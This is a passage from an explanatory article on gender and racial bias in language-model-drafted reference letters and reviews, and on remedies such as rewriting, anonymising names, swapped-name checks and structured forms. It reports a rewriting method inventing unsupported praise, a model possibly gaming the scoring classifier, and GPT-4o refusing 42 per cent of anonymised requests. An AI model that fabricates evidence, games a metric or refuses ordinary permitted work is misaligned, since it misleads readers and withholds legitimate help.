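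The results may be mixed because "be fair" does not specify which standard to meet. A model could add agentic praise to women's letters, remove it from men's, or avoid personal qualities altogether. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, for example, the model with neutral instructions treated women and men more alike in its own career essays, but it did so by using a stereotypically male, agentic default for both. Users should therefore test the exact wording of an instruction on the model they plan to use, and check its effects by race as well as gender.

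### Rewriting the communal sentences

Wan and Chang call their alternative Mitigation via Selective Rewrite. It has three steps:

1. The model writes a text as usual.
2. The agency classifier labels each sentence as agentic or communal.
3. The model rewrites the communal sentences to make them more agentic.

This remedy reduced overall bias in letters written by all three models, as the table shows. It gave the lowest overall bias in five of the nine combinations of model and kind of text, compared with two for the fairness instruction. But in three of the nine, it left more bias than using no remedy.

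Mistral's reviews of professors show how rewriting can fail. After rewriting, 69 per cent of the sentences about Black men were agentic, compared with 51 per cent of those about Black women. All eight groups had a higher agentic share than in the original reviews from the full benchmark, where it ranged from 36 to 48 per cent, but some gained much more than others. The method makes the reviews more agentic for every group but has no step to make the groups' shares more equal.

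The measurements are also biased towards the method, because the same classifier chooses the sentences to rewrite and scores the result. A model that learns to produce phrases the classifier labels agentic will score better, even if a human reader sees little difference.

A more serious problem is that rewriting can make a review inaccurate. In one of Wan and Chang's examples, a review says that Carmen, an accounting professor, goes out of her way to make sure that everyone is keeping up. The rewritten version says that she does this by "implementing effective teaching strategies", which the original never mentioned. In another, a professor who was approachable and willing to help becomes one who gives insightful feedback on assignments. These reviews were fictional, but in a real letter the model would be inventing evidence about a real person and removing praise for helpfulness that might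 have been true.

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, calls the choice of which outputs to rewrite "subjective and value-laden". Choosing to rewrite communal sentences assumes that they need repair, which contradicts the fourth position. A safer version would rewrite a sentence only when the notes contain a fact that supports the new wording.

### Supplying facts and hiding names

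This remedy directly improves accuracy, because a model given more facts has less to invent. The evidence that it also reduces the gender difference is indirect. In Wan and Chang's comparison letters, which were based on full biographies, the difference was about half as large, but those letters also differed in other ways. The facts should describe what Anna did, because an adjective such as "supportive" already reflects the referee's choice of register.

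Hiding the name is more direct, because a model cannot react to a name it has not seen. The referee can ask for a letter about "the candidate", with no name or gendered pronouns, and add them when the draft is finished. When Hoffstedde and colleagues removed names from résumés, the gap in scores had to close, because the women's and men's résumés were then identical and any remaining difference was noise.

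In their study, the software replaced each name with a tag marking a private person, and GPT-4o then refused 42 per cent of the requests. An ordinary phrase such as "the candidate" might avoid these refusals, but the researchers did not try one.

Real letters contain other clues to gender. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. They removed the names and replaced openly male words with female ones, so every "he" became "she". They then trained three models to guess each applicant's gender from the remaining text.

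The best of the three programs correctly identified 40 per cent of the women and 74 per cent of the men, an average of 57 per cent where guessing would give 50, so the remaining clues to gender were real but weak. Its overall accuracy was 63 per cent, lower than the 69 per cent it would have scored by always guessing "man", because 69 per cent of the letters were for men. Alexander and colleagues nevertheless describe the 63 per cent as well above chance.

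Removing those clues as well would deprive the reader of useful information. Words that pointed to women included "delightful" and "humanitarian", and words that pointed to men included "military" and "combat", but a doctor's humanitarian work or military service is part of the record. When the researchers masked the most revealing words, the best model's average fell by only about a point, and some sentences may no longer have made sense. Alexander and colleagues warn that stripping out such clues also hides candidates' good qualities and important experiences.

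### Checking a draft against its swapped version

A referee who has already used Anna's name can request a second draft with the same notes and Anton's name. If only Anna's draft calls her a pleasure to work with, the referee can check the phrase for accuracy, by asking whether the notes support it, and for equal treatment, by asking whether it would also belong in Anton's letter.

Two drafts are too few to show that a model is biased, but comparing them can help the referee notice sentences that they would otherwise accept without thinking, as the students with the stereotyping assistant did. An organisation that produces hundreds of letters or reviews can test for bias by running the swap on many sets of notes and comparing the averages.

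### Structured forms

A form can ask every referee about the same qualities. Emergency medicine in the United States has used a standardised letter since 1996. It combines ratings with a narrative of at most 250 words, and its instructions mention leadership and self-motivation as well as compassion and altruism. The instructions also ask about areas that need attention, so referees have a reason to mention weaknesses for every applicant.

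*The Standardized Letter of Evaluation Narrative* (Miller, McCarthy and colleagues, 2019) analysed the narratives for 822 of one programme's 1,117 applicants. Letters about women and men differed in only two of 16 word categories. Those about women had slightly more social words (23 per letter against 21) and more words about ability (2 against 1). The two groups of letters did not differ significantly in agentic, communal, standout or grindstone words.

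These results are encouraging but do not show that the form reduced bias. The study had no free-form letters for comparison, and many free-form letters from the same decade show little difference either. With 16 comparisons, about one would differ by chance. Many emergency departments also write these letters as a group, which might matter more than the form.

Miller and colleagues describe one study that did compare the two formats, a 2017 study by Friedman and colleagues of letters for applicants in ear, nose and throat surgery. The standardised letters mentioned women's appearance less often and called women "bright" more often. Women were still more likely to be called "team players" in both formats. On this evidence, a standardised form can remove some irrelevant comments, but it may not equalise communal praise.

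Referees' assessments are most accurate when the form asks for examples. A question such as "Describe a time when the candidate helped a colleague" gives a man who mentored others the same chance of credit as a woman who did. But if the referee has a language model fill in the form from a few notes, the model may invent examples where the notes don't cover a question.

### Rating scales

The rating scale beside the text can also affect how much room a reader has for bias. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* describes an online platform that replaced five stars with a thumbs up or down. After the change, the researchers no longer found racial gaps in workers' ratings or income. They think the new scale made customers ask whether the work was good, leaving less room for small deductions. In their online experiments, people reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality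 were more likely to give non-White workers low ratings on the five-star scale.

The new scale contains less information. According to Murray, writing for Rice University's business school, the researchers consider this a small loss because 85 per cent of customers were already giving five stars. That argument does not apply to a committee that must choose five people from a hundred good applicants. Once most of them have a thumbs up, the committee needs another way to choose among them.

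A two-point scale does not guarantee equal treatment either. Most of the models that Gao and colleagues audited favoured women even though they could answer only "yes" or "no". At the services firm, where managers chose between "performing" and "outperforming", women's results seemed to depend on agentic wording more than men's did. A short scale may help most when the question is whether someone did a defined job properly, whereas "outperforming" leaves a manager much more room to decide what counts.

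### Deleting communal words from women's letters

Advice lists often tell referees to avoid words such as "caring" and "warm" when they write about women. The best evidence for this advice is the psychology study in which professors gave lower ratings to applicants with more communal letters, though weaker research records may explain some of that difference.

Other evidence suggests there is no general rule. Communal words were associated with better scores at the services firm. In the emergency medicine letters, Miller and colleagues found that standout words were associated with interview invitations after adjusting for other wording, but social words were not. The study did not adjust for grades or test scores, so the link with standout words may arise because stronger applicants received more of them.

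Deleting communal praise is also out of proportion to the problem. In the psychology letters, the gap was about half a communal adjective out of three or four. A referee who removed all of them from women's letters would leave women with far fewer than men, which meets neither the standard of equal treatment nor that of equal averages.

The reader loses information as well. If the referee cuts every communal phrase from the second invented letter about Anna, the committee will learn her rank and the group's result, but not that she listened to her classmates or was generous. A children's ward would want to know this, and so would a research group that has to work with her for five years. If the other applicants' letters mention kindness, its absence from hers could look like a warning.

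Some training now recommends balancing agentic and communal praise instead. *Decoding the Reference Letter* (Mieso, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a 60-minute workshop for medical faculty with a tip sheet and an online calculator that identifies gendered words. The workshop teaches that both agentic and communal traits matter in a doctor of any gender. Every participant who completed the survey found it a valuable use of time. But Mieso and colleagues asked about satisfaction and intentions and did not examine letters written afterwards, so it is unclear whether the workshop changed how participants write letters.

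Balancing agentic and communal praise is a better rule than deletion, provided that the rule applies to everyone and the facts support the praise. If Anna's notes contain only communal achievements, the referee should look elsewhere for evidence of leadership or ability. If there is none, calling her "confident" for balance would be making it up.

### A procedure for referees and employers

A referee who uses a model could do the following:

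1. **List the facts first.** Include results, responsibilities and help given to others, with examples. Models given little more than a name made up most of what they wrote, and the gender difference was smaller in letters based on biographies.
2. **Draft without the name.** Use "the candidate" and avoid gendered pronouns until the draft is finished. Hiding names removed nearly all of the gender difference when models scored résumés, and the same logic applies to drafting.
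3. **Check every claim against the list.** Delete whatever has no support, including flattering additions. The rewriting method shows how easily a model can turn helpfulness into an achievement that nobody reported. Leung and colleagues also point out that only the person who signs the letter is accountable for it.
4. **Put ability in plain words where it is true.** In the experiments by Hochleitner and colleagues, more than half of recruiters chose the letter that praised ability, for women and men alike. Keep the communal facts that matter for the job.
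5. **Read the letter again with another name.** Reconsider any sentence that now seems out of place, and any doubt that was not intended. One openly negative sentence cost applicants almost a point out of seven.

An employer could do the following:

1. **Decide what counts before reading.** Heilman and colleagues review experiments in which people shifted the importance of criteria to suit their conclusions about women.
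2. **Ask every referee the same questions, with examples.** The evidence from standardised letters is suggestive rather than strong, but the change costs little.
3. **Test the scoring model on swapped names, and also on swapped wording.** Use the real prompt, job and cut-off, because results vary with all three. Repeat the test after adding any fairness instruction, for race as well as gender.
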